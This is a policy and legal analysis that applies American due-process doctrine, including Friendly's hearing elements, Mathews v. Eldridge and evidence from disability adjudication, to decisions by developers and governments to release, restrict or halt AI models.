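# How Much Procedure AI Oversight Decisions Should Receive

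## The decisions, the possible errors and the elements of procedure

An AI oversight decision is a decision by a developer or a public authority to allow, change, restrict or stop an AI model. Procedure means the steps the decider must take before or after that decision, such as giving notice, hearing objections, writing down reasons and allowing an appeal. More procedure tends to catch careless decisions, but it also takes time, during which a dangerous model may stay in use or a useful one may go unused. American courts and agencies have dealt with this tradeoff for decades, mostly in disputes over welfare payments, licences and public jobs, and their terms apply fairly well to AI.

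"Oversight" also has a narrower meaning in the AI literature. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses "human oversight" for people who watch a system at work and step in when it goes wrong, such as a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In this report, oversight decisions determine whether a model is available at all, in what form, and to whom.

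### Who decides, and who bears the result

The smallest oversight decisions concern models already in service. A developer rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), adjusts a filter that blocks certain requests, or swaps one version of the model for another. The developer makes these decisions alone, through an engineering team or, for larger changes, an internal review body. Customers are affected first, because products they built around the old behaviour may stop working. Small changes can still cause harm. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* that cheap steps after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, can change what a model can do.

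The next decision is whether to release a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. The developer makes this decision too, but a June 2026 US executive order called for a framework under which developers give officials access to a model for up to thirty days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it creates no licensing requirement. The public bears most of the harm from a mistaken release, while a mistaken delay deprives the developer of revenue and its would-be customers of the use of the model.

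A developer or a government can also limit who may use a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a two-week gated rollout in the summer of 2026. According to De Mooy, roughly 100 organisations were approved, and no criteria for approval were published. Such a limit treats people unequally, whereas a full release or a refusal would treat them alike. A small firm without access has to compete with a large one that has it, and independent researchers cannot examine the model.

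The most disruptive decision is a deployment halt, which takes a model already in use out of service for some or all users. A developer, a regulator or a minister can order one. For example, the US order of June 12, 2026 against Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone to comply. Whether a limit on access becomes a halt therefore depends partly on whether the developer can tell its users apart. A halt immediately disrupts universities, hospitals and banks that have built on the model, and they usually have no part in the decision.

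### False clearance and false restraint

Each of these decisions can go wrong in two ways. A false clearance allows a model or a change that the decider should have stopped. Suppose a developer's tests miss an easy way around a model's safeguards, the developer releases the model, and criminals use it to break into hospital networks. A false restraint stops or delays a model or a change that the decider should have allowed. Suppose a regulator holds a model back for three months because of an ability that every rival product already has, and security teams can't use it during that time to find flaws in their own software. In the Fable dispute, the government apparently feared a false clearance, while Anthropic thought the government was imposing a false restraint.

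False clearances are also easier to notice than most false restraints, because they may lead to a visible incident with victims. The harm from a false restraint before release is mostly invisible, because nobody can point to the flaw that a withheld model would have found. A mistaken halt is an exception, since customers notice it within minutes. A decision-maker who learns only from visible mistakes will therefore come to favour restraint in release decisions, regardless of which error does more harm.

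Some procedure reduces both errors, but much of it reduces one and increases the other. The economists Sah and Stiglitz worked out a simple case in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). An organisation chooses among good and bad projects. A single reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with probability p₂, and reviewers err independently. If two reviewers must both approve, these probabilities fall to p₁² and p₂². If approval by either reviewer is enough, they rise above the single-reviewer values to p₁(2 − p₁) and p₂(2 − p₂).

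Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let one reviewer pass 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones.

| Arrangement | Unsound models allowed (false clearance) | Sound models stopped (false restraint) |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, either may approve | 36% | 1% |

The second veto removes four-fifths of the false clearances and nearly doubles the false restraints. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the share of submissions that are sound and on how much is lost through each kind of error. Sah and Stiglitz value an arrangement at the expected gain from the good projects it accepts minus the expected loss from the bad ones. By this measure, and with the numbers above, if 95% of submissions are sound, as one might guess for routine updates, the second veto is worthwhile only when an unsound change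 does more than about eleven times as much harm as a sound one does good. If only half are sound, the harm need only be a little over half the benefit. This calculation leaves out the reviewers' salaries and the delay.

The independence assumption is optimistic, because two committees that read the same test report will tend to make the same mistake, and then the second committee adds little but delay. A more accurate test can raise p₁ and lower p₂ at once, which no rearrangement of votes can do.

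Technical safeguards involve a similar trade-off. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its safeguards greatly reduce misuse of the model for cyberattacks, but that many users find them "overly broad". A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also block some legitimate users. Similarly, requiring a regulator to hear the developer before ordering a halt prevents some false restraints, because the developer can correct a regulator who has misread the evidence. But it also means that a model that really is dangerous stays in use until the hearing is over.

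### Friendly's list

The standard inventory of procedural safeguards comes from Henry Friendly, a US federal appeals judge. Friendly (1975), in *Some Kind of Hearing*, asked what a person should get when the government is about to take something away. Crawford and Schultz, in *Big Data and Due Process* (2013), set out the eleven possible elements of a hearing that he identified:

- an unbiased tribunal
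- notice of the proposed action and the grounds for it
- an opportunity to argue against the action
- the right to call witnesses
- the right to know the opposing evidence
- a decision that rests only on the evidence presented
- the right to a lawyer
- a record of the proceedings
- a statement of reasons
- public attendance
- review by a court

Friendly regarded an unbiased tribunal and timely notice as basic to any hearing, but treated most of the other elements as options rather than a checklist. The case for including a safeguard is stronger when the interest at stake is more important and the safeguard is more useful, and weaker when the safeguard is more burdensome. He thought money spent on protecting people who turn out to have no case would probably come from the people who do have one.

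Lawyers agree that the decider must be unbiased but disagree about how much earlier involvement counts as bias, which matters for a developer whose internal reviewers helped to build the model. Notice must cover both the action and the grounds for it, but the grounds are easy to leave out. Anthropic, for example, complained that the June letter gave no specifics of the security concern. An opportunity to respond does little good without the grounds, because the developer has to guess what it is answering. Written reasons give a court something to review, help to keep decisions consistent across offices, and may make the outcome easier for the loser to accept. Friendly also saw them as a strong safeguard against wrong decisions, since an official who must justify a conclusion may discover that it has no justification.

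Not every element will suit every AI decision. Public attendance, for example, makes little sense where the evidence is a working method for breaking into computers. Crawford and Schultz met the same problem when they borrowed the list to protect people about whom companies make predictions from large data sets. They kept the unbiased tribunal, access to the evidence, the record and the reasons, but doubted that calling witnesses would help much against an algorithm. Their proposal is also a useful precedent because it applied the elements to private companies. The constitutional guarantee of due process binds only governments, so it does not require a developer's own review board to give anyone a hearing, and the board can treat the list as a set of design options.

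### From a log entry to a trial

Each element comes in weaker and stronger forms. For AI decisions the range might look like this:

| Element | A light form | A heavy form |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased tribunal | A colleague who did not write the change approves it | A judge with no tie to the developer or the regulator |
| Notice and grounds | A line in a public change log | Advance written notice of the action and the facts behind it |
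| Chance to respond | An address for objections | An oral hearing with witnesses |
| Access to evidence | A summary of test results | The full data, and questions to the people who ran the tests |
| Record | An automatic log entry | A transcript and a closed file of evidence |
| Reasons | One sentence | Written findings on each disputed point |
| Review | A second look by the same team | An appeal to a court |

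American agencies already use most of this range. Asimow (2023), in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, a report for a federal body that studies agency procedure, sorts their individual decisions into three types. Type A decisions involve a trial-type hearing before an administrative law judge under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act. Type B decisions involve an evidentiary hearing that another source of law requires. Type C covers all other decisions, which officials make using documents, interviews, inspections or negotiations. The official who considers an objection to a Type C decision has often taken part in making it. Many Type C decisions must still meet a legal minimum. Open Casebook's *Adjudication* summarises section 555 of the Act as requiring an agency that turns down a request to tell the applicant promptly and briefly state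 the grounds.

High stakes alone do not show that a decision about a frontier model needs something like a trial. Trial-type hearings often do not go to the weightiest matters. Social Security disability claims, each concerning one person's income, make up the vast majority of cases in Asimow's Type A, which requires such hearings. Type C, which does not require them, includes the approval of new drugs, bank charters and pipelines, as well as a forest ranger's choice of who gets the last campsite. A drug approval depends on research that experts can assess on paper, and much of the evidence about an AI model is of that kind.

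How much procedure a decision should receive also depends on what it takes away. Friendly thought it far more serious for the government to act against a citizen than to deny a citizen's request, and he ranked the loss of a professional licence among the gravest deprivations. He also considered ending a welfare payment worse than reducing it, and expelling a pupil worse than suspending one. By the same reasoning, a halt calls for more protection than a refusal to allow a release, and a full halt calls for more than a limit on some users.

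The law on entitlements supports the same conclusion. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) applies a rule from the Supreme Court case *Board of Regents v. Roth*, in which a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract. He had no legitimate entitlement to another year, so the Constitution gave him no right to a hearing or to reasons. A developer waiting for permission to release a model may be in a similar position, while one whose model is already in service has a better claim to a hearing. It is an open question exactly where an entitlement to develop or release a model would begin.

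### Before the decision or after it

How much harm a hearing can prevent depends on when it takes place. In the 1960s New York City could stop a family's welfare payments first and hear its objections later. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because a family wrongly cut off would have no means to buy food or pay rent while it waited. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to end disability payments before a full hearing. Those payments did not depend on financial need, so the Court expected a mistake to do less damage before the hearing.

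Even in the disability scheme, as Crawford and Schultz describe it, the state agency told the recipient its conclusion and summarised its evidence before payments stopped, and the thorough hearing came afterwards. Decision-makers can therefore split up the elements of procedure, giving notice and allowing a short written reply before they act and providing the rest later.

The timing of a review determines who bears the risk while the facts are in doubt. Reviewing a release beforehand protects the public but makes the developer and its customers wait, and reviewing it afterwards leaves the public exposed while the model is in use. When the decision is to halt a model, the public is exposed until a prior hearing ends, whereas a later hearing leaves the developer and its customers without the model in the meantime, perhaps for no good reason. Reviewing a decision afterwards also works only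 if someone can still undo it. A developer can withdraw a faulty update within hours, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

For any oversight decision, the designer of the process must choose which of Friendly's elements to require, how strong to make each one, and whether it comes before or after the decision. *Mathews* gave American courts a three-factor balancing test for making these choices.

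## The balancing test of Mathews v. Eldridge

The balancing test came out of a dispute over whether people receiving other benefits had the same right as welfare recipients to a hearing before their payments stopped.

### Welfare in 1970, disability in 1976

The twenty named plaintiffs in the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) had lost, or were about to lose, welfare payments in New York City. Juan DeJesus, for example, lost his for refusing counselling for a drug addiction he said he did not have. After the plaintiffs sued, the city adopted a new procedure. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts about eligibility with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that payments should end. The recipient then received a letter with reasons and had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could send a written statement but could not appear in person or question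 anyone. If the official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. A full hearing came later, and recipients who won it received the payments they had missed.

The Court held that this was not enough. Many recipients could not write well enough to argue a case on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them was poorly placed to speak for them. Before stopping payments, the city had to let the recipient address an impartial decider, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she could find one. The decider had to rely only on the evidence at the hearing and give reasons, though not a full opinion. The city argued that stopping payments promptly saved money. The Court answered that the state also had an interest in paying eligible people, and that this interest and the recipient's need together outweighed the extra expense.

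Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the majority had simply weighed one interest against another and that nobody could tell from its opinion how the next case would come out. Six years later, in Mathews, the Court weighed the interests again and reached the opposite result.

Powell's majority opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) recounts that Eldridge had received federal disability insurance since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In March 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to him that he appeared to have recovered, giving its reasons and offering him time to send more evidence. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine rather than a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled.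 The agency stood by its conclusion, and his payments ended after July.

He could have asked the agency to reconsider and then had a hearing before an administrative law judge. Instead he sued, relying entirely on *Goldberg*, and won in two lower courts. The Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting.

### How the Court applied the three factors

Powell wrote that a court deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires should consider:

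1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the function involved and the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would require

On the first factor, Powell counted only the loss of income while waiting for a final decision, because anyone who eventually won received full back pay. More than a year passed between the cut-off and a decision after a hearing. He accepted that the hardship could be significant, since a person too disabled to work can hardly take a temporary job. But the payments did not depend on financial need, so he thought savings, relatives' earnings or other public aid would often make up for the lost income.

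The evidence for this was thin. A brief supporting Eldridge cited median liquid assets of $940 for disabled workers' households in 1965. In dissent, Justice William Brennan, who had written the *Goldberg* opinion, called the majority's view speculative. He pointed out that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

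On the second factor, Powell contrasted disability cases with welfare cases, where a decision often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. He thought most disability decisions depended on medical reports, which doctors can give at least as well in writing as aloud. The agency's advance notice also let recipients answer the points that mattered. A recipient could not read the medical reports in the file himself, but a friend or relative could read them on his behalf.

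The two sides disagreed widely about how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rate ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions were counted. The higher rate covers only reconsideration decisions that were appealed. According to a footnote, 12.2% of all benefit denials were eventually reversed, but about three-quarters of those reversals came at the reconsideration stage, typically within two months. Excluding them lowers the rate to 3.3%.

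If both rates describe the same pool of cases, 1,000 adverse decisions would have divided roughly as follows:

| What happened | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reversed on reconsideration | 89 |
| Appealed further and reversed | 33 |
| Appealed further and upheld | 23 |
| Not appealed further | 855 |

The 58.6% is 33 out of 56 and the 3.3% is 33 out of 1,000, but neither is an error rate. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 58.6% probably overstates the agency's mistakes. The 3.3% treats all 855 people who went no further as correctly refused, though some may have been too ill or too discouraged to continue. Powell's own objection was that a reversal did not necessarily mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, because recipients could submit new evidence at any stage and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a fresh medical examination.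 He treated the figures as relevant but not controlling.

The third factor was mostly cost. Powell reasoned that if payments continued until a hearing, most recipients would ask for one, and the government would recover little of what it paid to those who lost. The parties' estimates of the expense varied widely, and he said only that the cost "would not be insubstantial". He also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who had designed the procedures.

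So the Court decided the case without a settled figure for the hardship, the error rate or the expense. I think the decision is much easier to defend as a judgment about which kind of evidence needs an oral hearing than as a calculation.

### The economic form, and Chicago's parking tickets

Economists would put the test as a rule about one safeguard at a time: add it when the errors it prevents, multiplied by the loss from each error, exceed its cost. In symbols, the condition is

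(e₀ − e₁) × L > c

where e₀ is the error rate without the safeguard, e₁ the rate with it, L the loss from one error and c the cost of the safeguard per case. The size of the reduction matters, not the starting rate. A process that gets 30% of cases wrong gains nothing from a hearing that would repeat the same mistakes. The cost has to include any new errors that the safeguard causes, such as payments to ineligible people who are waiting for their hearings.

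Hypothetical figures show why the choice of base mattered so much to Eldridge. Suppose a prior hearing costs $500 per request, including payments that the government never recovers, and a wrongful cut-off does $5,000 of harm. The hearing is then worthwhile if it prevents at least one error in every ten requests. Powell left out the people whose cases the agency corrected on reconsideration, and this example does too. Of the 56 who appealed further, 33 won, so the hearing easily passes the test. But if payments continued in the meantime and 800 people asked for a hearing, the same 33 successes would be only about 4% of requests, and the hearing would fail. It would pass again if at least 47 of the additional people had also been wrongly cut off, but nobody knew how many had been.

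Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, did put numbers into the test. Posner (1997), in *Ada Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, considered a system under which drivers contested parking tickets before private lawyers whom the city hired part-time. The officer who wrote the ticket did not normally attend, and the ticket itself served as evidence. The drivers argued that the officer had to be there for cross-examination. Posner's figures were a mixture of what the lawyers had told the court and what he supposed for the sake of argument:

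| Quantity | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets a year | 4 million | Stated at argument |
| Tickets contested | 5%, or 200,000 | Stated at argument |
| Contested in person | A third, or about 67,000 | Stated at argument |
| Hearings if officers had to attend | 134,000 | Supposed |
| Hearings that officers would actually attend | Half, or 67,000 | Supposed |
| Police time per attended hearing | 2 hours | Supposed |
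| Fine | $55 | Midpoint of the $10 to $100 range |
| Innocent drivers found liable | 5%, falling to 2.5% | Supposed |

Posner expected more drivers to ask for a hearing in the hope that the officer would not appear. Attending hearings would take 134,000 police hours a year, the working time of 67 full-time officers. The benefit to an innocent driver would be 2.5% of $55, or $1.38. He concluded that the Constitution did not require the officer to attend.

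His comparison sets a yearly cost to the whole city against an average benefit to one driver, but comparing both per hearing gives the same result. Each attended hearing would use two hours of police time to save $1.38, so attendance would be worthwhile only if an hour of an officer's time were worth less than 69 cents. The guesses could be badly wrong without changing this result. Even if the officer's presence eliminated an error rate of 50%, the saving would be $27.50, less than the $35 the city paid a hearing officer for one hour.

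Later evidence suggests that many of the tickets were wrong. City officials said that motorists won more than half of about 275,000 appeals a year, according to the ABA Journal's *Chicago Parking Ticket a Tough Case*. This is consistent with Posner's 5%, which was a guess about errors that remained after a hearing, while the officials were counting tickets thrown out at one. But it means that drivers who paid without contesting their tickets may have borne many of the errors. *The Cost of Erroneous Parking Tickets*, from the Chicago policy institute IRRPP, later checked tickets against the city's own records of parking restrictions and reported flawed tickets in all 77 of the city's community areas, with tens of thousands in some. Cross-examining officers at hearings would not have helped drivers who never requested a hearing.

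The city also offered an appeal to a court as a safeguard for drivers who lost, but filing the appeal cost $200 and the largest possible fine was $100. Posner called this remedy illusory and did not count it in the city's favor.

### Why the test applies to a class of cases

Powell wrote that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Eldridge had lost his house, but the Court did not ask whether a man in his position needed a hearing first. Deciding that person by person would be impractical, because an official would more or less have to hold the hearing to find out whether it would change the result. Officials also need to know in advance what they must do, and recipients need to know what they can demand.

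But an average can hide people who are much worse off. In *A Re-Evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* (1989), Carolyn Kubitschek, a lawyer who had represented hundreds of disability claimants, gives the example of a driving licence. A kidney patient in the countryside may need to drive to dialysis several times a week, while someone in a city may drive only on weekend trips. Kubitschek thought the test might entitle the patient to more protection before a licence is suspended.

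Dividing the class can reconcile her example with Powell's rule. A licensing agency could offer a prior hearing to anyone who shows a medical need to drive. This is worthwhile if the stakes differ enough and the agency can identify the group easily, for example from a doctor's letter, but not if sorting people takes as long as hearing them. An agency could also keep the ordinary process short and let the decider add to it when a case requires. Chicago's hearing officers could summon the ticketing officer, and Posner relied on that power as a safeguard.

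The outcome of a case can therefore depend on how broadly the court defines the class of people it considers. If the Court had considered only disability recipients with no savings and no other income, their position would have looked much like that of the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*.

### Mashaw's criticism and the replies

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, published the best-known attack on the test in 1976, the year of the decision. In *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, he argued that the Court had focused on technique and neglected the values that due process exists to protect. Accuracy is one such value, but he thought dignity, equality and being heard mattered too.

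Under the formula, a hearing that never changes a result is worth nothing, because e₀ equals e₁. Yet people may reasonably want to face the official who is about to take away their income, even if they expect to lose. The formula can also leave out equality. If two procedures produce the same number of errors, a court that looks only at the total would be indifferent between them, even if the errors under one fall mainly on people who write badly or cannot find a cooperative doctor.

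Mashaw also complained that the test requires facts courts do not have. The unsettled figures in the *Mathews* opinion support his point.

One reply is to count being heard as a benefit. If D is its value to each person, the condition becomes (e₀ − e₁) × L + D > c. Everyone who gets a hearing receives D, including those who lose, so even a modest value could justify many hearings. Counting D would probably not change the result for the Chicago drivers. If police time cost $30 an hour (an invented figure), a driver would have to value confronting the officer at nearly $59, which is more than the average fine. For a family about to lose its income, D might well be decisive. But nobody has a good way to measure D, and a judge who can choose any value for it can reach any result, which was Black's complaint in 1970.

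Defenders can also point out that the Court did not subject every protection to balancing. Powell took it as settled that a person must have some kind of hearing before finally losing a property interest, and described notice of the case and a chance to answer it as the essence of due process. On this reading, cost cannot justify removing that minimum, and balancing determines only the timing and form of any procedure added to it. This seems to me the strongest reply to the objection about dignity, though it does little to answer the one about equality.

 

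A theory based on dignity sets no limit on how much procedure to provide. Almost any extra hearing shows some respect to the person who receives it, but, as Friendly warned, other claimants may end up paying for it. Somebody still has to decide when another hearing is not worth its cost. The weight dignity deserves also depends on who is affected, and a company that develops AI models has a weaker claim to it than a family on welfare.

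A more modest defence is that the test was never a calculation. Lawson, Ferguson and Montero (2005), in *Oh Lord, Please Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood*, trace the framework to government lawyers who devised it to argue this case. They maintain that the Court offered it as a vocabulary for discussing fairness, not as a method for deciding or predicting outcomes. If they are right, missing data is less of a problem, because the three factors are only headings for an argument. But then the test also constrains judges less than one would expect from Posner's arithmetic.

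Kubitschek accepted the test but disputed the Court's assumption that officials applied the law in good faith. The Social Security Administration had at times declined to follow appeals court rulings except in the case of the person who had won. Kubitschek argued that, given this practice, the same three factors required a hearing before payments stopped. Congress had meanwhile reached a similar result by legislation. In 1983 it temporarily allowed recipients to keep receiving payments until an administrative law judge had ruled, and it had extended the measure three times by the time she wrote.

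Facts can also change after a court has applied the test. *Adaptable Due Process* (2020) gives the example of welfare agencies that began to cut off benefits through automated eligibility decisions. Recipients found these decisions difficult to challenge, and cuts to legal aid left fewer of them with a lawyer. Procedures that were adequate when caseworkers decided eligibility may therefore no longer be adequate.

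### Evaluation as part of due process

If courts lack facts, agencies could collect them. *Dialogic Due Process* (Parkin, 2019) proposes that courts use data from agencies' experiments with new procedures when judging what the Constitution requires. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that an agency has a duty to produce such data before it uses AI to decide who receives benefits.

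Their argument starts from the second factor. A court cannot weigh the risk of a wrongful deprivation if nobody has measured it, and it cannot estimate the value of an extra safeguard without knowing how many errors the safeguard would catch. An agency that adopts an untested system therefore exposes people to a risk of unknown size and makes the balancing impossible. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting AI without evaluation probably violates due process. They add that testing protects people directly, because an agency that finds a high error rate can decide not to use the system.

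The main example is Michigan, where the state's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud accused nearly 40,000 people and 93% of the accusations were wrong. Litigation was a poor remedy. The federal court refused to let the claimants sue as a class, which left four plaintiffs, and the outcome depended largely on the wording of the notices they had received. The supervisors were immune from suit because they had not violated clearly established law. Claimants did better in the state courts, which found that the use of untested automated decisions violated Michigan's constitution. But even a successful lawsuit came years after the accusations, and a test on a few hundred old files might have exposed the problem before the system went into use.

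Human administration can fail as badly. Missouri's food assistance agency required interviews but had too few staff to conduct them, and then refused people because they had not been interviewed. A federal court ordered the agency to report on its progress in answering calls and offering interviews. Measuring how well the existing process performs matters here too, because a new system that gets 10% of cases wrong may be an improvement on an office that gets 20% wrong.

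Ho and colleagues argue that such measurement is feasible, using the example of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. The agency has evaluated its telephone helpline for decades, partly through test calls, and in 2023 it reported that 90.4% of its answers on tax law were accurate. But such evaluations can go wrong. In 1989 the agency tested software that guided staff through the questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but government auditors found that the agency had not checked whether staff were using the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused to fund more of the experiment until there was further testing.

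The argument goes beyond current law under *Mathews*. The Court upheld the procedures in that case without a reliable error rate, and Powell doubted that statistics alone could show whether a process was fair. Courts are also reluctant to order agencies to conduct particular studies. The argument is much stronger as a principle for designing procedures, because an official who sets up a review process can require measurement without waiting for a court to rule that the Constitution requires it.

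Evaluation is itself a safeguard that imposes burdens, so the same formula applies to it. It is most useful when the result could change the decision. In the Chicago case, no plausible error rate would have justified bringing in the police, so a study of the error rate would have been wasted. In Eldridge's case, the error rate at which the answer changed could have been anywhere between 3.3% and 58.6%, so a careful review of a random sample of terminated claims, including those that nobody appealed, would have been very useful. A single study can also inform thousands of later decisions, whereas a hearing mainly benefits one person.

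Ho and colleagues want agencies to measure more than accuracy. They cite Mashaw's criticism and would include outcomes such as claimants' satisfaction, which could at least replace guesswork about how much people value being heard. Accuracy itself is difficult to measure. A test question about tax usually has a known answer, but the tax agency and its auditors still disagreed over which questions were representative. Whether a person is too disabled to work is often a matter of judgment, and an evaluator can only compare the first decision with a second, more careful one that may also be mistaken.

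## What disability adjudication shows about speed and accuracy

The disability programme that stopped Eldridge's payments is one of the best sources of evidence on what extra procedure achieves. Its examiners decide more than two million claims a year, applicants who lose can appeal several times, and researchers have linked the decisions to applicants' later earnings. Refusing a valid claim resembles a false restraint on an AI model, because someone goes without something they should have had. Awarding benefits by mistake resembles a false clearance, except that the loss is mostly money and the government can stop paying.

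### From application to court

A 47-year-old warehouse worker who can no longer work because of a back injury is a fairly typical applicant for disability insurance. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) examined 2.2 million claims, in which the average age was 47 and the most common complaints were of the back, joints and muscles.

He applies at a local office of the Social Security Administration, which turns him away at once if he has not worked long enough to be insured or still earns too much. Otherwise the claim goes to a state agency. An examiner there, who has no medical training but can consult a doctor or psychologist, collects his records and asks up to four more questions:

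1. Is the impairment severe, and likely to last at least a year or end in death?
2. Is it on the list of conditions serious enough to qualify by themselves?
3. If it is not on the list, can he still do a job he has done before?
4. If he cannot, could he do any other job, given his age, education and experience?

Checking the list is fairly easy, but the last question takes judgment. Examiners had to answer it for about 45% of the applicants Maestas and colleagues studied.

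If the examiner denies his claim, he has 60 days to ask for reconsideration by a different examiner. If he loses again, he has another 60 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, who asks the same questions but can hear him in person and accept new evidence. He can then ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision, and finally sue in a federal district court. A court that finds a legal mistake usually orders a new hearing instead of awarding benefits itself.

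The Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives these figures for fiscal year 2025, which ended that September:

| Stage | Decisions | Average time | Waiting at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | 2,361,000 | 226 days | 885,000 |
| Reconsideration | 605,000 | 241 days | 370,000 |
| Judge's hearing | 395,000 | 284 days | 281,000 |

The three averages add up to 751 days, not counting the time he takes to file each appeal. More recent figures are lower. The Social Security Administration (2026) told Congress that initial claims took 184 days on average in May 2026, and it put hearings at 266 days for the seven months to April.

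In recent years examiners have allowed between 35% and 40% of initial claims but only about 15% of reconsiderations. Judges awarded benefits more often, in 57.6% of their decisions in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *Official SSA Data*, a company's tabulation of the agency's figures.

Few claims reach court. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied appeals from 2008 to 2019 in *Social Security Disability* (2020). About 77% of the people who lost at reconsideration asked for a hearing, and 35% of those who lost at the hearing went to the Appeals Council. Only 3.1% of people who lost their appeals within the agency went on to court. In June 2026, according to Chronicle Legal, the Appeals Council had 42,380 cases waiting and claimants filed 1,823 new court cases.

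Disability examiners are clearing 13% more cases a week, according to the Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), but a drop in applications also helped them reduce the backlog. In fiscal 2025, they decided 256,000 more claims than came in. If applications had not fallen 9% from the year before, the difference would have been only about 44,000. The backlog then grew from 885,000 at the end of fiscal 2025 to 911,000 a year later, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

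Some of the work also moved up to the appeal stages. Initial decisions rose by 6% in fiscal 2025, while requests for reconsideration and for hearings each rose by 14%. One likely reason is that examiners refused more people. The Jackpot's *In the Last Year, It's Gotten a Lot Worse* describes an Urban Institute analysis that found more initial denials and an unusually large one-year fall in the approval rate, of almost 3%. We can't tell from these totals whether the extra refusals were mistakes.

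### Why reversals do not count errors

Maestas and colleagues followed claims that examiners had decided in 2005 and 2006 until the end of 2010:

| What happened | Share of applicants |
|---|---|
| Examiner allowed the claim | 32.7% |
| Examiner refused, applicant later received benefits | 32.5% |
| Examiner refused, applicant appealed to a judge and lost | 11.0% |
| Examiner refused, no appeal to a judge | 23.8% |

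Nearly half of the people examiners refused eventually got benefits, as did three-quarters of those who pursued their claims further. Neither figure is the examiners' error rate, because applicants bring new evidence and people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. Both reasons came up in *Mathews*.

The disability process takes long enough for new evidence to emerge. In 2006, applicants who reached a judge's decision had waited an average of 811 days since applying, and the warehouse worker's back may well have got worse in that time.

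The applicants who gave up also seem to have had weaker cases on the whole. Examiners had found no severe impairment in 35% of the applicants who went no further, compared with 18% of those who later won. Three years later, unsuccessful appellants were less likely to be working than people who had accepted the refusal.

Whether a refusal is reversed also depends on which judge reviews it. Of the 1,000 judges in Chronicle Legal's figures, 281 awarded benefits in fewer than half of their cases and 208 in more than 70%. Differences between local caseloads may explain some of this variation, but it is hard to treat a reversal as the correct answer when another judge in the same office might have upheld the refusal.

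The most important problem for AI is that nobody appeals an award, so mistaken awards never enter the reversal statistics. A regulator that judged its own accuracy by developers' appeals would likewise learn almost nothing about the releases it wrongly allowed, because developers would contest refusals but not approvals.

### How much depends on the examiner

A better way to study the decisions is to compare how different examiners decide similar cases. Maestas and colleagues could do this because state agencies assigned most new claims to the next examiner in line, a system managers described as a "round robin". Some examiners specialised by type of illness, which the researchers could adjust for, but otherwise claimants got a strict or lenient examiner by chance.

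About 8,700 examiners handled the claims. An examiner at the first percentile of leniency allowed 17% of claims, and one at the ninety-ninth allowed 64%. Adjusting for differences in their caseloads reduced the spread but did not remove it. To estimate how an examiner's leniency affected an applicant's long-run chances, the researchers calculated the examiner's allowance rate on everybody else's claims, so that the applicant's own case could not influence the measure. Having an examiner whose rate was ten percentage points higher raised an applicant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.3 percentage points.

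Extended over the full range of examiners, this implies three groups:

- 57% of applicants would get benefits in the end whichever examiner they drew
- 20% would never get them
- 23% could go either way

The last figure compares the strictest possible examiner with the most lenient. It falls to about 11% when the strictest and most lenient 1% of examiners are excluded. Giving every applicant an average examiner would change only about 2% of final outcomes. Disagreement between examiners also doesn't show which of them was wrong.

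The effect of the examiner is causal, because assignment was close to random. The study also provides the best evidence in favour of review layers. Maestas and colleagues estimated that 60% of *initial* decisions depended on the examiner, compared with 23% of final outcomes. Appeals and fresh applications evidently undo much of the effect of which examiner an applicant gets first. This shows that outcomes became more consistent, but not whether they became more accurate. It also doesn't show how much each layer contributes, because every applicant in the comparison could appeal.

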